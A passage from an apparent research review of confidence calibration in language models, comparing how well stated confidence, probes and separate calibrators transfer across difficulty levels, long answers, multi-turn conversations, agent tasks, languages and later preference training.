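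The last column shows results for a probe that reads the model's internal activity just before the answer. Xi and colleagues trained the probe only on TriviaQA, but its probabilities fell almost as far as accuracy did on the harder sets. The model therefore had information about how hard the questions were, but its stated confidence did not reflect it.

The researchers sampled the model's replies to TriviaQA questions, replaced each stated confidence with the probe's estimate, and trained the base version of the model on the edited replies. On the three harder sets, the average ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.542 to 0.113. It fell further, to 0.099, when they labelled every reply to a question with the probe's average estimate for that question.

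This is the clearest case of confidence falling with accuracy after training on easier questions. A model that always stated 73%, the original model's accuracy on TriviaQA, would have had an average ECE of about 0.47 on the harder sets. The supervised training started from a base model and supplied low confidences directly, so training didn't depend on the model sampling them.

On MATH-500, however, the probe's probabilities were wrong, although it still ranked answers well. This suggests that a change in difficulty is easier to handle when the kind of question stays the same. The probe was also much better at recognising questions the model could answer than at choosing between different answers to one question, where its AUROC was only 0.65. Recognising hard questions is enough to lower average confidence on a hard test, but it does little to help a user decide which of two conflicting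 answers to trust.

Accuracy gains also transfer poorly across difficulty levels. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted questions from six benchmarks into ten levels and found that training at one level helped less at another as the gap between them widened, whether the training questions were easier or harder. The study did not measure confidence, but its result suggests a risk when training raises accuracy and confidence together. If the rise in confidence carries over to harder questions but the accuracy gain doesn't, the model will be more overconfident on them than before.

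## Longer answers, conversations and agents

A biography written by a chatbot may give the right birthplace, the wrong employer and a doubtful date, so a single confidence level for the whole text is of little use to the reader. In a conversation, what the user says in one turn can change both the model's next answer and its confidence. In an agent, a model takes a series of actions, such as searching the web or running code, and most of them usually need to succeed. If all ten steps of a task must succeed and each has an independent 95% chance, the whole task has only about a 60% chance, so an agent that bases its confidence on the last step alone will be badly overconfident.

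In some studies of these settings the model states its own confidence, while in others a separate calibrator computes it. As with the correctness classifiers, results from a separate calibrator don't show that the model can state that confidence itself.

### Paragraphs with hedged claims

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to write paragraphs that qualify their claims with percentages or phrases such as "I believe". They call a paragraph calibrated if someone who relies on it can give calibrated probabilities for the answers to related questions.

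They trained Llama in two stages. First, they sampled several paragraphs on each topic and had another language model merge them into one, with each claim's confidence based on how often it appeared in the samples. Llama learned to reproduce the merged paragraphs. In the second stage, Llama wrote a paragraph on the topic of a TriviaQA question, and a trained reader model converted the paragraph into probabilities for the possible answers. The reward was the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Unlike in the toy task of Damani and colleagues, deliberate errors don't increase the reward, because a paragraph that omits the correct answer gets a very low reward.

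The comparison model learned from rewards for factual accuracy alone. In the tests on questions, a language model played the reader and had instructions to ignore its own knowledge. For biographies, Claude 2 split each text into claims and converted the hedges into probabilities. The last column assumes that the model trained in both stages was overconfident throughout:

| Test | Accuracy, both stages | ECE: accuracy reward only | ECE: first stage | ECE: both stages | Implied confidence |
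|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (used in training) | 65% | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 76% |
| Jeopardy questions | 66% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 75% |
| Science exams | 57% | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 78% |
| Biomedicine | 39% | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 73% |
| Biographies | 47% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 73% |

The comparison model expressed almost no doubt, since its ECE equals its error rate on every test. Calibration training helped on all the new subjects, and human readers confirmed the gain on TriviaQA (an ECE of 0.12 against 0.40). But the trained model's average confidence apparently stayed near 75% while its accuracy ranged from 39% to 66%. Always stating 65%, its accuracy on TriviaQA, would have given a lower ECE on all four new tests, from 0.01 on Jeopardy to 0.26 on biomedicine.

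Band and colleagues measured accuracy and ECE but not AUROC, so it is hard to tell how well the hedges separated true claims from false ones. But their plots of accuracy against confidence show a wide range of confidence levels on the new subjects, so the model had not simply learned to state an average. Hedging also led the model to make more vague but correct claims in biographies, which helped it reach 47% accuracy, compared with 40% for the comparison model.

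### A score after each sentence

In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. They trained the models on descriptions of people and things that users had asked chatbots about, then tested them on biographies and on PopQA, which here covers people, cities, films and companies. GPT-4o rated the accuracy of each sentence against web pages or Wikipedia.

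Because a sentence can be partly right, the researchers used a version of ECE that allows for partial correctness. They replaced AUROC with the rank correlation between confidence and accuracy, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means both follow exactly the same order.

After a first round of supervised training, each model had a second round of one of three kinds: more supervised training, reinforcement learning with a logarithmic reward, or DPO. The DPO pairs contained the same sentences twice, once with the correct scores and once with random wrong ones, so this preference training taught calibration directly. The results below are for fixed texts, where training could change only the scores:

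| Model | Test | Calibration error: untrained | Supervised | DPO | Rank correlation: untrained | Supervised | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Familiar | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| | Biographies | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| | PopQA | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Familiar | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
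| | Biographies | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| | PopQA | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.65 |

DPO transferred well on both ranking and calibration error. Reinforcement learning gave similar rankings, though Gemma's calibration error on PopQA was higher, at 0.18. Supervised training improved the ranking on new subjects but left the calibration error about as high as before training.

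One possible reason is that ordinary supervised training ignores how far a wrong score is from its label, a weakness that *ConfTuner* avoids. For one true sentence, the supervised model's most likely scores were 10, 0, 1 and 4, in that order, while those of the model trained by reinforcement learning were 10, 9, 8 and 7. This can't be the whole explanation, because a regression loss penalises more distant scores more heavily, yet using one raised the supervised model's calibration error on familiar texts from 0.15 to 0.20.

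The scores within a text also depend on one another. When Zhang and colleagues hid the earlier scores from Llama, the rank correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.52 for the version trained with DPO and from 0.57 to 0.43 for the version trained with reinforcement learning. Hiding the scores also made the input unlike the training data, which may explain some of the drop.

The researchers then tested the Llama models on short TriviaQA answers:

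| Llama 3 8B | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Supervised on long texts | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Reinforcement learning on long texts | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| DPO on long texts | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| *Rewarding Doubt*, trained on TriviaQA | 0.02 | 0.86 |

Training on long texts therefore partly carried over to short answers. The paper describes the result as close to that of *Rewarding Doubt*, but the DPO model's gain in AUROC over guessing was only about 60% of that method's. The supervised model had the lowest ECE, but its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

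### Hedges added by a separate system

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and rewrites its short answers. The system estimates a confidence, adjusts it by Platt scaling fitted on graded answers, and looks up hedging phrases that convey the adjusted level. Another model then adds those phrases to the answer. Three language models, used in place of human readers, judge how confident the result sounds.

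The researchers fitted the adjustment on one dataset and applied it to all three. The table gives the average reduction in calibration error over five models:

| Source of the confidence | Fitted on | MMLU | SQuAD 2.0 | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How confident the answer sounds | MMLU | 38% | 21% | 12% |
| | SQuAD 2.0 | 22% | 43% | 35% |
| | TruthfulQA | 22% | 47% | 40% |
| Token probabilities | MMLU | 47% | 39% | 38% |
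| | SQuAD 2.0 | 24% | 51% | 61% |
| | TruthfulQA | 60% | 49% | 42% |
| Agreement among 20 answers | MMLU | 50% | 31% | 34% |
| | SQuAD 2.0 | 30% | 59% | 50% |
| | TruthfulQA | 62% | 57% | 45% |

(SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension.)

Every combination improved, but Platt scaling captures nothing about individual questions, so it transfers as long as the answers in both datasets are miscalibrated in the same direction. Adjustments fitted on TruthfulQA sometimes worked better on MMLU than MMLU's own. According to Yeh and colleagues, this happens because a dataset with a weak bias produces a weak correction, and a stronger correction fitted elsewhere can do better.

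### Conversations in which the user objects

Pushback from a user can make calibration much worse. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three models factual questions and replied to each answer by asking something like "Are you certain about that?" or suggesting a different answer. They continued for up to five turns, stopping if the model changed its answer. The models had no confidence fine-tuning. From the first answer to the second, the ECE of their stated confidence rose in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, it rose from 0.22 to 0.42.

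Part of the cause is that accuracy fell, because Llama changed right answers to wrong ones far more often than the reverse. The confidence signal also became misleading. In about 24% of the conversations where Llama's token probabilities showed rising confidence, it had just replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

To address this, the researchers built MTCal, a small, separate neural network that estimates confidence from the model's internal activity and leaves the model unchanged. They grouped the answers at each turn by token probability and trained the network to predict each group's accuracy at that turn. On TriviaQA, MTCal's ECE for Llama was 0.05 on the first answer and 0.02 on the second. In one conversation, its confidence rose from 0.65 to 0.75 while the model kept answering "Henry IV" under pressure, then fell to 0.44 when the model switched to a wrong answer.

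Computing the target accuracies separately for each turn was essential, because good calibration on a mixture again did not guarantee good calibration on each part. A version that pooled all turns had an ECE of 0.08 over all conversations but 0.21 on second answers.

To test transfer, Zhang and colleagues fitted MTCal on TriviaQA and applied it to SciQ (science exams) and NQ (factual questions from web searches). They report that changing the dataset had only a marginal effect and that MTCal still clearly beat Platt scaling. However, only the subject matter changed, since the objections and the required answer length of one to four words stayed the same. The study did not include a model trained to state its confidence, so it did not test whether that skill holds up against an insistent user.

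### Agents

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) also uses a separate calibrator, for an agent that solves problems by writing and running code. The calibrator summarises the token probabilities from all the agent's steps in 48 numbers, including measures of how confidence changes between steps and how unstable it is within a step. A logistic regression converts these numbers into a probability of success.

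The hardest transfer test was GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants that require planning and tools:

| Calibrator trained on | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (last step's token probabilities) | 0.382 | 0.607 | 0.375 |
| Factual questions | 0.255 | 0.620 | 0.273 |
| Reasoning questions | 0.258 | 0.619 | 0.268 |
| Seven datasets of both kinds | 0.118 | 0.647 | 0.245 |
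| GAIA itself | 0.142 | 0.686 | 0.233 |

Training on seven datasets gave the lowest ECE, even lower than training on GAIA. The researchers see this as a step towards a universal calibrator, but the pooled calibrator's Brier score was barely better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%, and the calibrator trained on GAIA was better at separating successes from failures. The calibrators in the last two rows also drop unhelpful features, while the single-domain calibrators keep all 48. With all 48, the pooled calibrator's ECE was 0.128, so dropping features explains little of its advantage over the single-domain calibrators. The larger amount of training data may explain more.

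Transfers between individual datasets show more clearly what fails:

| Trained on | Tested on | ECE: trained on test dataset | ECE: transferred | AUROC: trained on test dataset | AUROC: transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.082 | 0.070 | 0.729 | 0.732 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.102 | 0.304 | 0.706 | 0.629 |
| MMLU-Pro | MATH-500 | 0.048 | 0.081 | 0.816 | 0.792 |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.031 | 0.504 | 0.644 | 0.645 |

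On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the transferred calibrator's probabilities were useless, but its ranking was as good as that of a calibrator trained on the exam. The researchers attribute the failure to different patterns of reasoning. A change in accuracy is a simpler explanation, since the agent seldom succeeded on this exam and the ranking did not suffer. On GPQA the ranking also got worse, so adjusting for accuracy could repair only part of the error.

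*DualStake* tests the skill directly, because the agent states its own confidence. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer questions from NQ and HotpotQA by searching Wikipedia, then tested it on those two datasets and six others. They also trained versions with RLCR and with a reward for correctness alone. Averaging the published scores separately for familiar and new datasets gives:

| Training | Familiar: ECE | Familiar: AUROC | New: ECE | New: AUROC |
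|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| RLCR | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| DualStake | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.70 |

The ranking transferred almost completely for both calibration methods. The ECEs are harder to interpret, because always stating 42%, roughly the agent's accuracy on the familiar datasets, would have given an ECE of about 0.16 on the new datasets, slightly better than either method. Temperature scaling of the correctness-only agent had a lower average ECE over all eight datasets than DualStake (0.15 against 0.18), but its AUROC was only 0.54, and its Brier score was 0.249, almost exactly the 0.25 that always stating 50% would give.

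DualStake's reward may explain why its calibration was mediocre even on familiar questions. The agent gains its stated confidence $c$ if the answer is right and loses $c$ if it is wrong, with $c$ limited to between 0.1 and 0.9. For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is $(2p-1)c$. The agent therefore does best by stating 90% when its chance of being right is 60%, and 10% when its chance is 40%. Because this is not a proper scoring rule, it teaches the agent which side of 50% an answer falls on, which helps it rank answers by how likely they are to be right more than it helps it state accurate probabilities.

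All eight datasets contain questions with short factual answers and are used with the same search tool, so *DualStake* tests new questions within one kind of agent task. None of these studies trains a model to state its confidence on ordinary short questions and then tests it on long answers or agent tasks. The original RLCR model was trained on HotpotQA with the passages supplied, and a first test could give it the same questions with a search tool instead of the passages. The subject would stay the same, so any loss of calibration would come from having to find the evidence.

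## New languages

No published study appears to have trained a model to state its confidence in one language and then tested it in others. The test would be easy to run because several collections of exam questions exist in a dozen or more languages. A researcher could train a model on English questions with any of the methods above, then test it on the same held-out questions in English, Spanish, Hindi and Swahili. For now, the evidence comes from related signals: the probability a model assigns to its chosen option, probes of its internal activity, and the confidence stated by models that were not fine-tuned to state it.

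Before chatbots, multilingual models fine-tuned on a task in English could often do the same task in other languages. Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues (2022), in *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models*, found that these models' probabilities were poorly calibrated in low-resource languages (those with little training text) and in languages very unlike English. Temperature scaling helped, and a few examples in the target language often helped substantially more. Yang, Dan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs*, found that a temperature chosen on a small multilingual set worked better than one chosen on a larger English set. The multilingual temperature also helped in some languages missing from that set, such as Swahili and Korean.

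### English against other languages

Newer models still do worse outside English. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested eight families of open models on two collections of human-translated multiple-choice questions, covering over 100 languages between them. Their measure of confidence was the probability of the chosen option. These are results for five of the families on MMMLU, which has exam questions in English and 14 other languages:

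| Model | ECE, English | ECE, other languages | AUROC, English | AUROC, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Aya | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Olmo3 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

The AUROC was lower outside English for all eight families, and the ECE was higher for all but Olmo3. Aya was overconfident in every language, including English, while LLaMA3 tended to be underconfident outside English.

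LLaMA3's fivefold gap in ECE may be overstated, because some of the published figures are inconsistent. In Chinese, the model got 23% of the questions right, with an ECE of 0.42 and an AUROC of 0.51. An ECE of 0.42 adds at least 0.42² = 0.18 to the Brier score, and confidence that can't separate right from wrong answers adds another 0.23 × 0.77 = 0.18. The Brier score should be about 0.35, but the published figure is 0.20.

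On free-form questions, the gap was closer to twofold. Zhou and colleagues also asked LLaMA3 to state its confidence from 1 to 9, without training it to do so. On factual questions, its ECE was 0.27 in English and 0.41 in other languages. On school mathematics, it was 0.13 in English and 0.24 in other languages.

Part of the poor calibration in other languages comes from the model's last layer. A model processes text in a series of layers and normally uses only the last to produce token probabilities, but they can be calculated from earlier layers in the same way. In English, calibration improved all the way to the last layer. In most other languages, it was best a little earlier, from about layer 24 of 32 in LLaMA3.

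For each language, Zhou and colleagues used separate graded questions to find the layers that were better calibrated than the last one, then averaged those layers' probabilities. This cut LLaMA3's ECE on MMMLU from 0.22 to 0.06 and raised its AUROC from 0.64 to 0.73. Evidently, the earlier layers held information about which answers were right, and the last layer had partly lost it. Aya's ECE fell from 0.24 to 0.11 but its AUROC stayed at 0.68, so the method corrected only that model's level of confidence.

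### A probe trained in one language

In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a probe on a language model's answers in one language and tested it on answers in others. The probe uses a weighted average of the activity in all the model's layers to estimate the probability that an answer is right. They trained it mainly on French answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, then tested it on English, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese without further training.

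The questions were the same in every language and needed short free-form answers. One set was factual, and the other consisted of exam questions with the answer options removed. GPT-4.1 models graded the answers and agreed with native speakers on about 90% of a sample, though less often in Japanese.

For comparison, the researchers trained probes in each test language and also prompted the untrained model, in that language, to state a confidence from 0 to 100. The table gives results for Qwen3 8B, with the probes reading its activity at the end of the answer:

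| Questions | Language | Accuracy | AUROC: French probe | AUROC: own-language probe | AUROC: stated | ECE: French probe | ECE: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | French | 18% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| | Spanish | 18% | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| | Russian | 13% | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| | Japanese | 12% | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Exam | French | 27% | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
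| | Spanish | 26% | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| | Russian | 22% | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| | Japanese | 22% | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.63 |

The probe's ranking transferred well to Spanish, the closest language to French, but badly to Japanese on the factual questions. When the researchers repeated the experiment with each language in turn as the source, ranking transferred best between closely related languages with the same script. Japanese was the hardest language to transfer to, though not always the hardest to transfer from.

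The probe's probabilities transferred less well than its ranking. A constant confidence equal to the model's French accuracy would have given an ECE of at most 0.06 in Spanish, Russian and Japanese, far lower than the probe's.

Qwen3's stated confidence had a much higher ECE than the probe but ranked the exam answers about as well. It averaged between 74% and 88% in each of the four languages, while accuracy was never above 27%. Confidence fine-tuning would therefore mainly need to lower the overall level, and since Qwen3 was overconfident in all four languages, a correction learned in one might help in the others.

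#### Whether similar accuracy explains calibration transfer

Kyriakou and colleagues report that calibration transferred best between languages in which the model's accuracy was similar, as expected from Bayes' rule. But differences in accuracy are too small to explain the largest calibration errors. On the exam questions, accuracy was 27% in French and 22% in Russian. That difference should change the correct probability of any answer by at most 7 percentage points, but the French probe's ECE in Russian was 0.42. On the factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy was 27% in French and 24% in Spanish, yet the French probe's ECE in Spanish was 0.54, with an AUROC of 0.77.

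The results for probes trained in English also suggest that the change in accuracy is not the main cause of the worse calibration. Averaged over both models, both sets of questions and five test languages, accuracy changed by 14 percentage points for English probes and 6 for French ones. Yet compared with a probe trained in the test language, the ECE was 0.12 higher for English probes and 0.13 higher for French ones. If accuracy were the main cause, the English probes should have been much worse calibrated than the French ones.

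A likely explanation is that changing the language shifts the model's activations as a whole, which raises or lowers all the probe's outputs together. That would make the probabilities inaccurate but preserve much of the ranking, and an offset fitted on graded answers in the new language could correct the probabilities. It is unclear whether stated confidence has the same weakness, because the model computes it with all its later layers rather than a single fixed formula.

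### Thresholds set in English

Many programs act on a model's confidence automatically, for example by accepting answers whose confidence is above a threshold and passing the rest to a person. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested whether thresholds set in English work in other languages. They studied 25 "decision models", language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each option of a question, such as which tool to use or whether a request is harmful. The models answered the same questions in English and up to 13 other languages.

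For each model, the researchers chose the lowest threshold at which accepted answers were 95% accurate in English, then applied it to the other languages. These are averages over the 25 models, with changes in percentage points:

| Language | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Accuracy above the English threshold | AUROC, English → language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% | 0.895 → 0.853 |
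| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% | 0.882 → 0.856 |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8% | 0.880 → 0.856 |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% | 0.882 → 0.868 |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | 93.1% | 0.878 → 0.851 |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% | 0.898 → 0.877 |
| All 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | 92.6% | 0.889 → 0.867 |

Confidence fell in every language, but on average only about half as much as accuracy. In Tamil, this raised the error rate among accepted answers from 5% to 10%. The difference between the two drops varied by task. In reasoning, accuracy and confidence both fell by 1.4 points, while in content safety accuracy fell by 4.3 points and confidence by only 1.3.

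Bayes' rule predicts that confidence will fall less than accuracy whenever accuracy falls. For example, if right answers keep an average confidence of 90% and wrong ones 60%, a 10-point drop in accuracy lowers overall confidence by only 3 points.

The AUROC also fell, so lower accuracy again explains only part of the problem. New thresholds set with 200 graded questions per language restored the accuracy of accepted answers to 94.7%, but the models then accepted only 73% of answers on average and 60% in Tamil, compared with 85% in English.

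Translation quality accounts for part of these losses. When Du and colleagues gave the models both human and machine translations of the same questions, the models did better on the machine translations in all 23 comparisons. On Tamil reading comprehension, accuracy was 84% with the human translations and 93% with a language model's translations, compared with 99% in English. A machine-translated test can therefore make transfer look better than it would be for people who write in the language.

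#### Fine-tuning in English only

The researchers also fine-tuned three base models themselves, which is the nearest thing so far to the missing experiment. The training loss, cross-entropy, is a proper scoring rule for the option probabilities, although the models never wrote them out. In the table, the lag is how many points less confidence fell than accuracy, averaged over the 13 languages:

| Base model | Training | Change in accuracy | Lag | Change in accuracy, Tamil |
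|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | None | −2.8 | 3.0 | −3.9 |
| | English only | −3.5 | 2.1 | −4.6 |
| | English and 13 others | −2.6 | 1.1 | −4.0 |
| Qwen3.8 | None | −6.0 | 2.5 | −21.4 |
| | English only | −5.3 | 0.9 | −19.6 |
| | English and 13 others | −4.4 | 1.0 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | None | −5.1 | 2.5 | −16.3 |
| | English only | −5.2 | 1.2 | −15.3 |
| | English and 13 others | −4.5 | 1.8 | −12.5 |

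English-only training reduced the lag for all three models. For Qwen3.8, the ECE outside English was about the same after training only in English (0.090) as after training in all 14 languages (0.097). Training data in the other languages helped accuracy more, especially in Tamil. Calibration of option probabilities can therefore transfer quite well from English, even to a language in which the model is much less accurate.

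Training for other purposes can worsen calibration in new languages. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three models to follow instructions using data in high-resource languages. On exam questions in 42 languages, one training set raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 2B from 33% to 37% but also raised its expected calibration error from 0.05 to 0.32. In Yoruba, which was absent from the training data, confidence rose but accuracy did not.

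Label smoothing, which trains the model to give incorrect tokens a little probability, kept Gemma's ECE at 0.04. It did not help in Du and colleagues' experiments, where the lag was 1.8 points with smoothing and 1.1 without, a difference small enough to be noise.

### Lower accuracy, weaker signals and habits of expression

A model's stated confidence could be miscalibrated in a new language because its answers are less accurate, because it is worse at estimating which answers are correct, or because it expresses the same level of doubt differently.

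Lower accuracy is the most broadly supported explanation. Accuracy fell for every model in every language that Du and colleagues tested, and that alone would explain much of the lag in confidence. But the size of the fall is uncertain because it depends on the grader as well as the translation. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) found that ten models did 19.8 points better on English exam questions than on Hindi ones when a program checked the chosen option, but only 3.8 points better when a language model graded the same answers.

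There is strong evidence that option probabilities are a weaker signal outside English, where their AUROC was lower in the studies by Zhou and colleagues and by Du and colleagues. Guessing explains some of the difference. LLaMA3 got only 27% of the four-option questions right in Yoruba, so many of its right answers were probably lucky guesses, and no signal can distinguish those from unlucky ones.

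The signal inside the model may be just as strong, at least in well-resourced languages. The probes that Kyriakou and colleagues trained separately for each language did about as well in Russian and Japanese as in French. All six of their languages have plenty of training text, so this may not be true of Yoruba or Tamil.

How well uncertainty measures work also depends on the language in which a model reasons. *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning* (Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues, 2026) compared nine such measures in 22 languages. When the questions stayed in a low-resource language but the models reasoned in English, the measures worked much better, and the gap between low- and high-resource languages closed. The models apparently understood the questions, and the weakness arose when they wrote out their reasoning in that language. Stated confidence was the best measure for larger models,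 so reasoning in English may be a practical way to improve it too.

Isolating habits of expression requires keeping the answers fixed and changing only the language in which the model judges them. Yeom and colleagues did this, measuring confidence as the probability that a model assigns to "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct. Switching that question among six languages changed the average ECE by up to 0.04 and the AUROC by at most 0.02. French gave the lowest ECE, and Korean or Chinese the highest.

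The average effect is small compared with ECEs of 0.27 to 0.37, but the probability given to a single answer can change completely. One correct French answer got a probability of 1.00 when the request was in English or French and less than 0.001 when it was in Chinese or Hindi. The labels "True" and "False" stayed in English throughout, which may have contributed.

Habits matter more when models express doubt in words. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had GPT-4o answer exam questions with a phrase showing how sure it was, and native speakers rated the phrases. In Japanese, 59% of the phrases were weak, like "I think". In Mandarin, 80% were strong, like "I am 100% sure", compared with 42% in English. GPT-4o's accuracy was almost the same in Japanese (77%) and Mandarin (76%), so knowledge can't explain the difference. The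 phrases follow habits that linguists have documented among speakers of these languages.

Numerical confidence may be less affected by how much people hedge in a language. In the tests by Kyriakou and colleagues, Qwen3's implied average confidence was about 85% in Japanese, no lower than in Spanish, although people hedge more in Japanese. This result comes from one small model without confidence fine-tuning, and the study was not designed to measure this.

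The same hedge can also affect readers differently in different languages. Rathi and colleagues asked bilingual speakers whether they would rely on an answer or look it up, and the same people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English equivalent. A model that learned in English exactly how strongly to hedge could therefore leave Japanese readers too confident if it translated its hedges literally.

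## Later preference training: whether learned calibration survives

In the tests so far, the questions changed but the model stayed the same once its confidence fine-tuning was over. In practice, a developer may go on to train the model for helpfulness or style, and that training has no reason to preserve its confidence numbers. A direct test of what happens would have three steps:

1. Train a model to state its confidence, then measure calibration and discrimination on the training subjects and on new ones.
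2. Give the model ordinary preference training, with no label or reward for confidence.
3. Repeat the measurements on both sets of subjects.

The test also needs a copy of the original model that gets only the preference training. Without it, we couldn't tell whether the calibrated model had lost a learned skill or had changed as any model would under preference training. Refitting the confidences on some graded answers would help show whether preference training had changed only their level or also their ranking.

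No published study appears to have tested whether learned verbal calibration survives later training, whether with DPO, RLHF or ordinary instruction tuning. The available evidence comes from models that never had confidence fine-tuning, from token probabilities, and from experiments in which confidence fine-tuning came after the other training.

### Two findings from 2023

OpenAI reported in 2023 that post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, made GPT-4's calibration worse. It measured calibration using the probabilities the model gave to its answers on multiple-choice questions. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites this result as evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF can damage calibration while accuracy improves.

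One proposed cause is "preference collapse", which *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes in its review of earlier work. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 70% and another 30%, and each is right that often. If judges usually prefer the first answer, preference training may raise its probability to 99%, although it is still right only 70% of the time.

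Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) reported seemingly more encouraging results for preference-trained models in *Just Ask for Calibration*. They asked five of these models to state their confidence and compared it with the models' answer probabilities. Because some companies hid the token probabilities, the researchers estimated the answer probability by sampling ten answers and counting how many agreed with the most common one. They also tried asking for four guesses, each with its own probability, and keeping the most probable guess.

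| Model | Test | ECE: ten samples | ECE: stated, one guess | ECE: stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | TriviaQA | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| | SciQ | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.451 | 0.389 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| | SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | TriviaQA | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.075 |
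| | SciQ | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.432 | 0.440 | 0.372 |

(The paper describes its ECE as using squared gaps, so these figures may not be comparable with ECEs from other studies.)

Across models including Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B Chat, stated confidence had lower ECE than confidence estimated from sampled answers in 12 of 15 comparisons when the model gave one guess, and in 14 of 15 when it gave four. But stated confidence was not always better for picking out errors. On trivia and science questions, Llama's sampled answers were a better guide to which answers to trust.

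The two findings are compatible because they compare different things. The GPT-4 report compared the calibration of answer probabilities before and after post-training, while Tian and colleagues compared answer probabilities with stated confidence in models that had already been post-trained. Stated confidence can be the better calibrated of the two even if preference training damaged both. Consistent with OpenAI's finding, Tian and colleagues also found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama 70B's token probabilities. Neither study measured stated confidence before preference training, so neither shows how that training affects its calibration.

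### Calibration at successive stages

*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration in OLMo 2, whose developers published a copy of the model after each stage of post-training, using the average probability of the tokens in its answers to TriviaQA. Every post-trained version was more miscalibrated than the base model, so the damage is not limited to preference training.

The researchers then had the base model score the post-trained model's answers, without writing any of its own:

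| Post-trained model | Test | ECE: its own token probabilities | ECE: base model's probabilities | ECE: stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| | Natural Questions | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TriviaQA | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| | Natural Questions | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| OLMo 2 7B | TriviaQA | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| | Natural Questions | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

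On the study's four free-form datasets, stated confidence had a lower ECE than the model's token probabilities in 11 of 12 cases. The pattern from 2023 therefore also holds in newer and much smaller models, although their stated confidence was still poorly calibrated.

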